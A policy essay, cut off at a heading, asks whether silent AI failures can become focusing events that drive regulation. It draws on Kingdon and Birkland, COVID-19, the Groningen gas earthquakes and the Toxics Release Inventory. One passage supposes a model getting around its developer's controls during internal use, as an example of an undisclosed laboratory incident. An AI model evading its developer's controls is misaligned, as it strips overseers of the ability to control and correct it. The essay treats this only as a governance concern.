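# Can silent AI failures become focusing events that drive regulation?

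## What a focusing event is, and what makes a failure silent

A focusing event is a sudden, rare and harmful event that pushes a problem onto the government's agenda. Policymakers and the public learn of it at about the same time. Oil spills, plane crashes and earthquakes are the usual examples. Political scientists have used the idea since the 1980s, mainly to explain why a legislature can ignore a danger for years and then pass a law about it within months.

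People who want stricter rules for artificial intelligence (AI) often expect them to follow a disaster. *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety*, an article in the British newspaper *The Independent* (Cuthbertson, 2025), reported expert warnings that no one may take the risks seriously until a catastrophe happens.

Many AI failures, unlike an oil spill, are silent. Neither the victims nor the public can perceive the harm when it happens, and it becomes known only if somebody detects it and somebody discloses it. For example, an intruder may copy a company's data and leave the original in place. A model may make the same mistake in decisions about thousands of people for years, while each person sees only their own decision. Or something may go wrong inside a laboratory and only the staff hear of it. Whether a silent failure can drive regulation depends on which features of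 a disaster move governments to act.

### Streams, windows and pushes

The term "focusing event" comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* drew on interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy. Kingdon described policymaking as three streams that run side by side, each at its own pace, rather than as a sequence in which a government identifies a problem, officials draw up options and a minister picks the best one. The problem stream consists of the conditions that compete for policymakers' attention. The policy stream consists of the proposals that experts, officials and advocates have worked out, often long before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, the balance of parties, pressure from interest groups and politicians' sense of the national mood.

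A policy window opens when, at the same time, people are paying attention to a problem, a workable proposal exists, and the politicians in office have a motive to adopt it. Windows close quickly. Attention often moves to another problem before officials can consider the options from scratch, so somebody may have to prepare the solution in advance (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016). Kingdon calls the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They work on a proposal and then look for a problem to attach it to.

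Problems reach policymakers partly through indicators, which are regular measurements such as the unemployment rate or the crime rate, and partly through feedback on existing programmes. Kingdon thought that these were usually not enough, and that problems "need a little push". Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, identifies the three kinds of push that Kingdon had in mind. The first is a crisis or disaster. The second is a symbol that suddenly catches on, such as the CAT scanner, which was new and expensive when Kingdon did his interviews and came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. The third is a policymaker's own experience, such as an illness in the family.

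Kingdon also noticed that harm gets more attention when it happens all at once. Flying is safer than driving, but a plane crash kills many people in one place at one moment, while road deaths are spread out. Events close together in time also add to each other's effect. Every mention of aviation accidents in Kingdon's transport interviews came in 1979, after a midair collision over San Diego in late 1978 and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago a few months later. Silent AI failures therefore seem less likely to produce rules, because when a model wrongs people one at a time, the harm is spread out like road deaths.

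### Birkland's definition

Kingdon's concept was loose, and Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, turned it into something researchers could measure. Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, compared the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The book defines a "potential focusing event" by these conditions:

- It is sudden.
- It is relatively rare.
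- It does harm, or it reveals the possibility of harm in the future.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or on a "community of interest", a group of people with something in common.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it virtually simultaneously.

Rarity matters because people get used to things. Birkland suspects that events which become frequent may stop focusing attention at all. Suddenness and simultaneity together mean that no major group in the field can plan for the event. An oil company can't prepare for a tanker running aground the way it prepares for a scheduled hearing, because the accident comes without warning and regulators and the public learn of it at the same time.

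The word "potential" is there because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will attract. Birkland measures deaths, the value of the damage and the number of people who might be affected, then tracks what happens to the agenda over about two years. So the theory is retrospective, as he admits. The word also keeps the theory from being circular. If researchers used "focusing event" only for disasters that had changed the agenda, the claim that focusing events change agendas would be true by definition.

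### Exxon Valdez and Three Mile Island

Birkland's research on the *Exxon Valdez* spill shows how visible damage can lead to regulation. In March 1989 the tanker ran aground in Alaska and spilled oil along a coast that most Americans thought of as untouched wilderness. Television showed oiled birds and sea mammals to viewers across the country. Congress had been stuck on oil spill legislation for fourteen years, but it passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, and Birkland credits public outrage over the highly visible damage with ending the deadlock. Lobbying changed too. After the spill, environmental groups testified before congressional committees more often and mentioned spills by name. Oil industry representatives testified less often, and when they did, they discussed oil spills in general.

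Ten years earlier, in March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania lost coolant and partly melted down. Experts widely consider it the most serious accident at a US nuclear power plant, but it did no visible damage and by all accounts killed no one. The nuclear industry was much more willing to testify than the oil companies would be after their spill, because it could argue that the plant's layers of backup systems had worked and the accident was therefore a success. No photograph contradicted that argument. According to the summary of *After Disaster*, the accident's "intangible effects" had "less concrete results" than the spill.

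The two events differ in more than visibility. Nuclear power had already polarised American politics by the late 1970s. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, whom Birkland cites, date the collapse of the old pro-nuclear arrangement in Washington to 1974, five years before the accident, so there was less left to change. Birkland attributes the different outcome to both the polarisation and the ambiguous damage. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) likewise found that the effects depend on the kind of event and on how the groups in the field are organised. The fourteen-year deadlock before the spill presumably also made it easier to legislate afterwards, because it left a good supply of draft bills, or in Kingdon's terms a full policy stream.

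The comparison does support the narrower claim that when harm is intangible, the organisation responsible can publicly dispute that there was any harm without looking absurd. A company that has lost a copy of its customers' records, with no known misuse so far, is in much the same position as the nuclear industry was in 1979.

### How much an event can do alone

Birkland has since become more doubtful about his own theory. He had assumed that a disaster brings new information about causes, narrows the argument and so makes a sensible remedy easier to choose. In the 2019 paper he argues that a large event soon becomes a symbol, and each group gives it whatever meaning suits its existing aims. After the September 11 hijackers carried weapons past airport checkpoints and forced their way through cockpit doors that did not lock, Congress dealt with screening and doors. But the attacks also revived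 nearly every older proposal about aviation security, and the USA Patriot Act, which made terrorism easier to prosecute, included many provisions that the political right had wanted for years. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, people blamed guns, video games, parents and school budgets. Congress passed harsher penalties and money for school security, which were among the few measures it had the power and the votes to pass.

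Birkland concludes that focusing events can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but "do not by themselves create new politics and policies". He also wants to restrict the term to events with a definite time and place, excluding symbols and personal experience. An AI failure with no moment of disaster might still influence legislation as a symbol, much as the CAT scanner did. Kingdon would have called that a focusing event, but under Birkland's narrower definition it is a different process, one that mostly reinforces what people already half believe.

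*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) cites research by O'Donovan (2017) that found single events tend not to open policy windows. These windows open as a government accumulates experience of the same problem, and the experience of neighbouring jurisdictions may count too.

A much larger study, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), compared the natural disasters of 2007 to 2011 in 85 countries with changes in each country's policy for reducing disaster risk up to 2015. Most countries reported some improvement, but it had no general relation to the number of disasters, the deaths, the people affected or the economic losses. If anything, countries with more exposure reported slightly less improvement. Because the study tested the number of disasters as well as their severity, it also gives some reason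 to doubt that repeated disasters drive reform. The evidence is limited because governments scored their own progress, on a scale of one to five, and eight years is a short time to observe policy change. An average over 85 countries also can't rule out that a particular disaster led to a particular law. Chile and Japan had similar exposure relative to their own histories, but only Chile reported a large change. Still, the finding counts against the claim that disasters generally lead to reform.

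Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Focusing Attention, Defocusing Policy*, offer a theory of how attention after climate disasters fails to turn into policy. They assume that voters treat a disaster as evidence about a hidden danger and give that evidence too much weight. Voters don't see a silent failure, so they have no evidence to overweight.

Attention also fades. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" in five stages. At first, only specialists worry about a problem. The public then discovers it with alarm and is optimistic that it can be fixed. Next, people realise what a solution would cost, and their interest gradually declines. In the last stage, the issue gets little attention apart from occasional revivals. Downs thought the problems most likely to go through this cycle had three traits. They hurt a minority much more than they hurt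 most people, they arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. Downs was writing about problems such as poverty and smog, but a faulty automated system that saves an agency money, wrongs a few per cent of its clients and gives reporters nothing to film has all three traits. On his account, public interest in such a failure should die down soon after the news breaks.

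Something may still remain after attention fades. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested Downs's idea in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, using 2,071 changes in the organisation of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982. They counted each time an agency was created, replaced or abolished. Most policy areas had a clear peak decade. In the areas where a before-and-after comparison was possible and the rise was marked, such as defence, welfare and education, activity was on average 66 percent greater after the peak decade than before it. Some of that increase may reflect the growth of the federal government, but it fits Downs's remark that the institutions set up during the alarm almost always outlive it. A brief burst of attention can therefore be useful if somebody uses it to set up something permanent.

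### Which conditions a silent failure lacks

DeLeo and colleagues checked COVID-19 against each of Birkland's conditions and found that it met only some of them. The table applies the same test to three kinds of silent failure: stolen data, a model that is biased against some of the people it assesses, and an incident that stays inside an AI company's laboratory.

| Condition | Copied data | Biased model | Incident inside a laboratory |
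| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sudden | Perhaps, but nobody outside sees it happen | No; the error repeats with each decision | Often, for the staff who are there |
| Rare | No; data breaches are common | No; a wrong decision looks like any other | Unknown, since outsiders have no count |
| Harmful, or reveals future harm | Yes, mostly future harm | Yes, though only statistics may show it | Yes, usually as a warning |
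| Concentrated on a place or group | Weakly; the victims may share nothing but a supplier | Often on one group, whose members don't know they share a cause | Confined to one company |
| Known to policymakers and public together | No | No | No |

The harm condition holds in every column, so silent failures are not mild. The simultaneity condition fails in every column, while the other conditions fail only in some, for different reasons.

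Data exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of a system, is silent because it leaves the owner's files intact. The damage comes later, if somebody uses the copy, and by then a fraud victim may be unable to trace the fraud to the theft. A biased model is a less clear case because its victims notice the outcome. Rejected loan applicants know they were rejected, but they can't see that the model was wrong, or that it was wrong in the same way about thousands of others. Without that knowledge, the rejections don't become a public problem. The laboratory incident may be the most dramatic of the three and the least harmful so far. A model that gets around its developer's controls during internal use may hurt no one, but if anyone outside knew about it, it would fit the part of Birkland's definition that concerns future harm very well.

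Disclosure could turn a silent failure into a potential focusing event. When a company announces a breach, legislators and voters learn of it at the same time, and for them the event is sudden. But the announcement is weaker than a disaster in one respect, because the company has already known about the breach for days or months. It can choose when to announce, line up its lawyers and write the first description of what happened, whereas nobody has that head start in the disasters Birkland describes.

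### Undetected harm and undisclosed harm

A failure can be silent because nobody knows about the harm, or because a company or an agency knows and has not told anyone. The disclosure lag, the time between the start of a harm and the day the public learns of it, can include periods of both, and they need different remedies. A law that compels disclosure can shorten the time an organisation withholds what it knows, but does little about harm the organisation has never detected unless the law also requires it to look.

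Silent AI failures are hard to detect, even with monitoring. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviews how developers and regulators monitor AI systems in use. Developers run automated filters and review logs, but incidents whose effects are spread thinly may escape the companies that build and run the systems. Detection then depends entirely on reports from the people affected, who can't perceive a silent failure. The paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents, but those were incidents a person could notice. It also notes that AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses, which mature high-risk industries collect routinely. Incidents that stay inside a laboratory are very often near misses.

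A failure can also stay silent because no rule requires the company to disclose it. Many countries have no general AI law and rely on reporting duties written for other purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that an AI incident with no personal data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction may trigger none of these duties, "however severe its consequences".

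The records that researchers use also leave out undisclosed failures. AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies, defines an incident as an event that "becomes public". This weakens the main alternative to a focusing event, the indicator. A steadily rising count of some type of failure, for example, might move a government without any single disaster. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes something similar, in which researchers would follow each type of AI incident through six phases, as epidemiologists follow an infectious disease, and each phase would call for its own measures. But epidemiologists get case reports from doctors and laboratories, while an AI count that relies on what journalists find will rise and fall with the journalists' interest.

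### Lupo's argument and four questions

*Risky Artificial Intelligence* (Lupo, 2023) is an early and fairly full statement of the hope that incidents will bring AI regulation. Lupo, a researcher at Italy's National Research Council, describes the history of high-technology regulation as "a path studded with incidents" and thinks it plausible that AI will follow it. The precedents are strong. After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain moved responsibility for offshore safety from its energy department, which also oversaw production, to an independent safety regulator. The release of dioxin from a chemical plant at Seveso, Italy, in 1976 gave a decisive push to the European Seveso Directive. International rules on the English proficiency of pilots and air traffic controllers followed an analysis of seven accidents that had killed 1,460 people.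 *Bridging the Gap* (2021), a paper on cooperation in AI policy, had already claimed that high-profile incidents had shifted AI policy, citing a discriminatory algorithm in the British visa system as one example.

Lupo's precedents are nearly all loud, which makes them hard to apply to AI. The main exception is road safety, where the pressure came from some 50,000 American deaths a year in the mid-1960s. A death count is an indicator, and about the hardest kind to ignore. Lupo's list also includes only technologies whose accidents led to rules, and Birkland concedes that his own field tends to study areas where disasters are common. Neither approach would turn up a harm that nobody noticed.

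One part of the argument applies better to silent failures. Lupo argues that incidents matter largely because they yield information. An investigation reveals how a technology protected by trade secrets works, and regulators learn where it fails. This can happen without public alarm, so a silent failure could in principle improve the rules if an investigator learned of it. In 2023, the systems needed for this barely existed. Lupo found that none of 108 ethical guidelines for AI set up a structured system for analysing incidents, and the public incident databases relied on media coverage.

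A failure can stop short of producing a useful rule at several points, whether it influences policy through attention or information. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, treats agenda setting, adoption and implementation as distinct phases, and an issue can get through one and fail in the next. Silent failures can also stall before any of these phases begins, which gives four questions to ask of any case.

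1. **Did anyone notice?** It matters who did, whether victims, journalists, outside researchers or the organisation itself, and how long the disclosure lag was.
2. **Did the failure reach the agenda?** Hearings, bills and sustained news coverage are the usual measures. Signé reports a finding by Schiff (2024) that public attention to AI on social media leads the attention of US policymakers when the subject is the economy, but not when it is ethics. A biased model may therefore cause plenty of public discussion and no hearing.
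3. **Did a legislature or regulator adopt a rule?** A rule that came after a failure did not necessarily come because of it, so one has to ask whether the proposal was already on its way.
4. **Did the rule reduce the harm?** DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law after a disaster is no proof that anybody learned from it, since many such laws only add money to existing programmes. With silent failures the answer is unusually hard to read. A rule that makes organisations look harder and report more will raise the number of recorded failures, even if the true number is falling.

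## Slow-onset hazards in the cases of COVID-19 and the Groningen gas earthquakes

A slow-onset hazard is a danger that builds up over months or years with no clear starting moment. Examples include droughts, epidemics, and a biased model that repeats its error with every decision. Such hazards do not meet Birkland's condition that a focusing event be sudden, yet some have led to new laws. COVID-19 dominated the agenda of the US Congress within weeks, while the earthquakes that gas extraction caused in the Dutch province of Groningen took decades to change national policy.

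### Creeping crises

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) defines a "creeping crisis" as a threat, evolving over time and space, to widely shared values or the systems that keep a society alive. Smaller "precursor events" foreshadow it. It receives uneven attention, and the authorities deal with it only partly or not at all.

The definition combines the growth of a danger with the growth of attention to it, but one can grow without the other. During the American AIDS epidemic, people died for years while politicians avoided the subject. The Reagan administration began to treat the disease as a full-blown health crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. His death gave the growing danger what Kingdon would have called a symbol.

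Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2021) argue in *Understanding the Creeping Crisis* that precursor events can hide a crisis as easily as they reveal it. One example they list is the build-up of personal data held by companies and governments. The problem surfaces now and then as a leak or a hack, and each incident looks separate and manageable. They compare this to a near miss at a busy airport. Investigators identify an inattentive controller, the airport deals with the controller, and everyone moves on with "a false sense of closure", although too many planes still use the airport.

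The concept is loose because almost any neglected problem gets "varying degrees" of attention, and people can often tell a precursor from an ordinary incident only in hindsight. It is more useful for describing how neglect persists than for predicting which neglected problem will become a crisis.

### How much attention COVID-19 received

DeLeo and colleagues compared the attention that COVID-19 drew in the United States with the attention that earlier outbreaks drew. For each of the 103 quarters from the start of 1995 to the third quarter of 2020, they counted the entries in the Congressional Record that mentioned COVID-19, SARS, avian influenza, swine flu or Ebola. The Congressional Record is the record of what members say on the floor of Congress. They also counted the *New York Times* stories that used those terms in the headline or opening paragraph. Then they tested how much both counts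 rose with the number of human cases of each disease that the World Health Organization (WHO) reported worldwide.

They used negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts that vary widely. They also standardized the case numbers, so each coefficient describes the change in attention associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in cases, which for COVID-19 was about 1.73 million. The coefficient was 0.706 for the Congressional Record and 3.394 for the *Times*. They interpreted these as increases of almost 70 percent in entries and more than 300 percent in stories.

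Those percentages look too low. A negative binomial regression normally estimates the logarithm of the expected count, so a coefficient must be exponentiated to give a multiplier. On that reading, entries roughly doubled (e^0.706 ≈ 2.03) and stories rose about thirtyfold (e^3.394 ≈ 29.8). The intercepts (3.238 and 4.003), which give the expected count when every disease is at its average level, support this. As plain counts they would make no sense, because the average quarter had about 40 entries and 183 stories. As logarithms they correspond to about 25 entries and 55 stories, which is the right order of magnitude.

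The thirtyfold figure is not believable as a general rule either. Only three of the 103 quarters had any COVID-19 cases, so at least one of them must be more than five standard deviations above the average. If 55 stories are multiplied by thirty for each of five standard deviations, the model would predict more than a billion *New York Times* stories in three months. The same calculation for Congress gives several hundred entries, which is plausible. The study is good evidence that COVID-19 drew far more attention than earlier outbreaks, but it can't show how much attention another million cases would bring. The study itself advises caution because it had only nine months of pandemic data.

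The result for avian influenza is less prominent but may matter more for silent failures. An increase of one standard deviation, only about eight human cases, went with roughly a third more entries in the Congressional Record. The outbreak never infected more than 120 people in a year, but officials worried that the virus might start to spread from person to person. Congress can apparently respond to very few cases if its members believe that many more may follow.

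COVID-19 got all this attention while meeting only part of Birkland's definition. It was rare and harmful, but DeLeo and colleagues found that it failed the other conditions:

- **Sudden:** Chinese officials reported a cluster of infections on December 31, 2019, and the first known spread within American communities came in late February.
- **Concentrated on a place or group:** the pandemic was global, though it hit some groups much harder than others.
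- **Known to policymakers and the public together:** US health agencies were preparing in the first week of January, while widespread news coverage began only in February and March.

### Relief without prevention

Between March and the third quarter of 2020, Congress passed eleven laws in response to the pandemic. The first provided $8.3 billion in emergency funds and became law two days after its introduction. Three weeks later, the CARES Act authorised $2 trillion. Others extended small-business loans, veterans' education benefits and help for Americans returning from abroad.

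By the usual measures, the pandemic opened a very wide policy window. Yet DeLeo and colleagues found that none of the laws Congress passed in response tried to change institutions to prevent a similar crisis. The closest Congress came to learning was loosening the spending rules of the Paycheck Protection Program, a loan scheme, after small businesses complained. Congress also learned to hold hearings remotely, which a commission had recommended after the September 11 attacks.

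Timing explains part of this. During an emergency, a government has to pay for the response first, and Congress was barely meeting in person. The paper considered reform of the public health system likely once the pandemic receded. But it also noted that Congress had acted much the same way during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, when most of the policy it enacted paid for vaccines.

Money may be another reason. *Defocusing Disasters?* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) also models the cost of climate disasters, which destroy output and force the government to rebuild, leaving less money for prevention. This result is theoretical and concerns climate policy, but it fits what Congress did in 2020. A silent failure would at least not strain the budget in this way.

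### Speed and duration

COVID-19 affected the policy agenda as a focusing event would, although it was not one. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that indicators and focusing events lie on a continuum, and they sort outbreaks by how long they last and how fast cases accumulate.

| | Lasts weeks to a couple of months | Lasts several months to more than a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cases accumulate gradually** | Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s: little attention from US policymakers | Avian influenza: time to prepare before a pandemic arrives |
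| **Cases accumulate rapidly** | SARS in 2003: a spike in attention that soon fades, with little learning | COVID-19: dominates the agenda and opens several policy windows, mostly for relief |

When cases mount quickly for a long time, people stop following each one. They notice milestones, such as the hundred-thousandth death, and come to think of the whole series as a single event, so a statistic can begin to have the same effect as a disaster.

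Avian influenza is the case most relevant to prevention. Because cases rose slowly, American policymakers had time to review how the government organised its response to health emergencies and who would be liable if a vaccine did harm. These preparations were modest, but policymakers made them before the pandemic they feared, whereas the COVID-19 laws were passed during one.

The typology is an untested proposal. It is based on infectious disease in one country, and the paper does not examine whether SARS changed any policy. It also sets no fixed line between gradual and rapid, leaving that to context.

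### Groningen's dismissed warnings

In *Not all crises are created equal*, Moolenaar studied what earthquake victims in Groningen wrote online about COVID-19 and found that they experienced the pandemic and the earthquakes as a compounded disaster. By then the earthquakes had been going on for more than forty years.

Prospectors found the Groningen gas field, one of the largest in the world, in 1959. The Nederlandse Aardolie Maatschappij (NAM), a joint venture of Shell and ExxonMobil, began extracting gas in 1963. The Dutch state took most of the revenue, and at the peak in the 1980s gas supplied about 18 percent of its income.

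Residents felt the first light tremors in 1976. In their chapter on Groningen in *Understanding the Creeping Crisis*, Verdoes and Boin recount that ministers attributed the tremors to fighter jets breaking the sound barrier. On Boxing Day 1986, an earthquake of magnitude 2.8 shook the town of Assen, in an area with no natural earthquakes. Meent van der Sluis, a local geographer, blamed gas extraction. A spokesperson for NAM, the gas field's operator, called the idea a fairy tale, and the national meteorological institute, KNMI, which also monitors earthquakes, rejected it too. By then, geologists in the United States and France had established that gas extraction could cause earthquakes. NAM also argued that nobody could trace the origin of the shocks because nobody was monitoring them. There was indeed no local monitoring until KNMI installed the area's first seismometer in 1989.

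An official committee that included NAM and KNMI accepted the connection between gas extraction and earthquakes in 1993, thirty years after extraction began. It expected no earthquake above magnitude 3.3. A magnitude 3.4 earthquake struck four years later, and KNMI raised the estimated maximum to 3.8 and then to 3.9. The Dutch parliament later set up the Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry into Natural Gas Extraction in Groningen, which had powers to hear witnesses under oath. *Groningers before Gas*, its final report, found that everyone involved had treated 3.9 as a firm ceiling. KNMI's analysis had given only an 84 percent probability that the strongest earthquake would not exceed 3.9.

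Verdoes and Boin give two reasons why the Groningen crisis went unrecognised for so long, even though residents could feel the earthquakes. The first is that the country depended on the gas for heating and revenue. The second is that NAM and the economics ministry, whose shared interest was profit, actively suppressed attention to the problem. The Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry's findings support the second claim. The committee concluded that the parties involved had deliberately limited research on the field, and that parliament had received incomplete or incorrect information. The 1963 partnership agreement between the state and the oil companies stayed secret until 2018, when a resident found it in the National Archives.

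The harm in Groningen was only partly silent. Householders could see the cracks in their walls, but NAM held much of the evidence about what caused them, and until 2015 it also decided who got compensation. The householders were in much the same position as loan applicants rejected by a biased model.

### From the Huizinge earthquake to closure

On August 16, 2012, an earthquake of magnitude 3.6 struck the village of Huizinge. People ran from their homes, and a video of soup tins falling off supermarket shelves spread on YouTube. Residents filed about 2,500 damage claims. It was the strongest earthquake recorded in the province up to then, and it finally brought the gas earthquakes to national attention.

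Yet the Huizinge earthquake was only a tenth of a magnitude point stronger than one near Middelstum in 2006, which had led to some 400 claims and hardly any interest outside Groningen. The Huizinge earthquake lasted longer, and residents had formed a campaign group, the Groninger Bodem Beweging, in the years between. The mining regulator's response was probably the biggest difference. Two of its employees reanalysed the data using only earthquakes from the Groningen field, whereas KNMI had pooled all Dutch earthquakes linked to gas. They concluded that stronger earthquakes were possible and that the data did not establish an upper limit on their strength. In January 2013 the regulator advised the government to cut production as quickly as was realistic. The earthquake had frightened people, and the reanalysis gave them reason to see all the earlier, smaller ones as warnings.

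The attention did not produce a rule at first. The economics minister, Henk Kamp, commissioned fourteen studies and argued that cutting production by 20 percent would lower the chance of a magnitude 3.9 earthquake over the next fourteen years only from 7 percent to 5.6 percent. The issue then dropped off the agenda for months, and extraction reached record levels that year. The Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry found that GasTerra, the company that sold the gas, had told the ministry in the spring that it could still influence the year's volume, but civil servants told it to carry on.

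Pressure then grew from several sources. A provincial committee put the earthquakes back on the agenda in late 2013, and the government began reducing extraction in 2014. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, annulled extraction decisions in 2015 after local authorities and campaigners appealed. A 2016 law required NAM to prove that its gas extraction had not caused the damage people reported. In 2017 another court ordered prosecutors to investigate whether NAM was criminally liable. The Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry describes this order as a "game changer", because Shell and ExxonMobil no longer wanted NAM to bear responsibility for the consequences. The field was also becoming less attractive financially. Verdoes and Boin put the compensation bill at about 1.2 billion euros by the end of 2017, and the cost of strengthening buildings at a further 10 billion.

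In January 2018 a magnitude 3.4 earthquake hit the village of Zeerijp, and the government decided to end gas extraction by 2030. After another of the same size in 2019, it brought the date forward to 2022. The Zeerijp earthquake was weaker than the one at Huizinge and no stronger than the 1997 earthquake in neighbouring Drenthe, after which experts had only revised their estimate of the maximum magnitude. Both of NAM's shareholders had drawn up plans to stop even before Zeerijp. The earthquake seems to have settled the timing of a decision that court rulings, rising costs and years of protest had already made likely.

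From 2022, some thirty years after Van der Sluis's warning, the government allowed extraction only in an extremely cold winter. This addressed the cause of the earthquakes, but pressure differences underground can still set them off for decades. By early 2023 the Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry had counted almost 1,600 earthquakes and more than 267,000 damage claims. Workers had finished only about 30 percent of the necessary reinforcement on more than 27,000 buildings.

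### How slow harm gains attention

COVID-19 gained attention because an indicator rose so fast that people treated the rise as an event, while the Groningen earthquakes gained it because one precursor was large enough to represent all the others. Silent AI failures could gain attention in either way. A steep rise in data breaches carried out with AI might alarm a legislature as rising COVID-19 cases did, or one striking incident might help people make sense of many they had overlooked.

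Rising counts and large precursors both depend on measurement. Somebody has to collect the count and publish it often enough for the rise to show. Somebody also has to be able to link a large precursor to the smaller incidents before it, as the Dutch regulator did with more than two decades of seismometer records. Without those records, the Huizinge earthquake might have been treated like the airport near miss, with a round of repairs and no change in production.

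COVID-19 is a poor model for silent harm in one respect, because people were visibly dying of it. Hospitals filled up, and by early 2021 the disease had killed more than 2.3 million people. No stolen database or biased model produces anything like that, so how quickly Congress acted is weak evidence of how it would treat a silent failure. The avian influenza result only partly answers this objection, since the few people who caught that virus were also visibly ill.

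Antimicrobial resistance, in which bacteria evolve to survive the drugs used against them, is a closer match for silent AI failures. It spreads unseen, and its effects are scattered across many hospitals. *The challenges experts face during creeping crises* (Zaman, Rubin and Staupe-Delgado, 2024) compares how the WHO promoted antimicrobial resistance with how the United Nations climate body promoted climate change. The WHO relied on formal, top-down, science-led engagement. It made the problem better known and offered well-supported solutions, but had less success getting it onto the global political agenda. The climate body worked more informally with a broad coalition of advocates, and climate change has stayed on the agenda. Two cases can't prove that strategy made the difference, since climate change also has fires and floods that television can show. But they suggest that good evidence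 and a ready solution may not be enough to get an issue onto the agenda when its harm is hard to see.

Even visible disasters may now attract less attention than they used to. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) argues that the flood of information, misinformation and political polarisation during COVID-19 weakened the power of later events and of the stories advocates tell about them. The paper used Google Trends to track public interest in eighteen hurricanes, six each before, during and after the pandemic. Interest was significantly lower during and after the pandemic than before it.

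The evidence for a lasting change is thin. Six storms are a small sample, and people pay much more attention to hurricanes in the highest wind categories, so differences between the storms could explain part of the drop. Google Trends measures a topic's share of all searches, which can fall because people are searching more for other things. A drop in searches also doesn't necessarily mean fewer hearings or bills.

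There is better evidence that people tire of a continuing disaster. Grist's *Psychic numbing* cites a Pew poll that found 57 percent of Americans were following COVID-19 news very closely in March 2020, but only 37 percent by mid-October, although the disease was still killing large numbers of people. If interest in a deadly pandemic can fall that far in seven months, a rising count of AI failures probably won't hold the public's attention for longer.

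## The Toxics Release Inventory and the compulsory disclosure of pollution

The public can learn about slowly accumulating harm all at once if a government collects the figures and publishes them together. The Toxics Release Inventory does this for pollution. It is a public American database in which factories report how many pounds of toxic chemicals they release each year. Congress created it after a very visible disaster, but the emissions it covers were routine, mostly legal and largely unknown. When the first figures came out in 1989, they made headlines, lowered share prices and gave Congress an argument for a new air pollution law.

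### From Bhopal to section 313

On December 3, 1984, a storage tank at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, released more than 30 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, over the people living nearby. *Danger Downwind*, a National Wildlife Federation report (Poje, Dean and Burke, 1989), put the toll at nearly 3,000 dead and 100,000 permanently disabled. A smaller leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, in August 1985 made such accidents a domestic concern for Americans. It put 100 people in hospital, according to Environmental Protection's *EPA Marks 25th Anniversary of EPCRA* (2011).

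Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986. Much of it was a direct response to the Bhopal accident. It required local committees to write emergency plans, and companies to notify the authorities immediately if they accidentally released an extremely hazardous chemical. Section 313 went further and required manufacturers to disclose their routine releases every year, even though the accident had revealed nothing about routine releases.

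The act included the section because a few people had prepared it in advance. David Sarokin and Warren Muir, researchers working with the environmental group INFORM, proposed such an inventory in a 1985 *New York Times* opinion piece, according to Wikipedia's *Toxics Release Inventory*. They also explained the idea to congressional staff, and Ronald Outen, a Senate committee staffer, helped turn it into legislative language. Graham and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, call the section a last-minute addition that few people noticed. Neither the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nor most environmental groups took much interest, because publishing numbers seemed weak compared with pollution limits backed by penalties.

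Sarokin and Muir were policy entrepreneurs in Kingdon's sense, and they could build on the right-to-know laws that about 30 states already had. Those laws grew out of a 1970s campaign to tell workers what chemicals they handled. Congress made its own list of chemicals by merging the lists that New Jersey and Maryland used.

### How the inventory works

At first only manufacturers with at least ten full-time employees had to report. For 1987, the first year, a factory had to file if it made or processed more than 75,000 pounds of a listed chemical, or used more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. The 75,000-pound threshold fell to 50,000 pounds for 1988 and to 25,000 from 1989. The list had 308 individual chemicals and 20 chemical classes.

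A factory fills in a standard form for each chemical, stating how many pounds it released during the year into air, water, land and underground wells, and how many it sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal. The EPA compiles the forms into an annual report and a database in which anyone can look up a single factory. The law limits what a company may withhold as a trade secret.

Section 313 does not cap any release, so a factory that emits a million pounds of a chemical complies with it by reporting the release correctly.

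The sponsors said that disclosure would be simple because companies already had the data, but Graham and Miller found that this was only partly true. Executives had to add up the releases from all their factories and sign the reports, often seeing a company-wide total for the first time. So the law dealt with some undetected harm as well as undisclosed harm. However, it did not require companies to measure anything, and they could choose among several methods of estimating their releases.

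The EPA can add chemicals and industries to the inventory, and it has done both. It nearly doubled the number of chemicals in 1995. Metal mines, power stations and several other industries began reporting for 1998. In 1999, 108 metal mines accounted for about half of all reported releases, so for its first decade the inventory had left out what turned out to be the largest source.

### The first figures, 1988 to 1989

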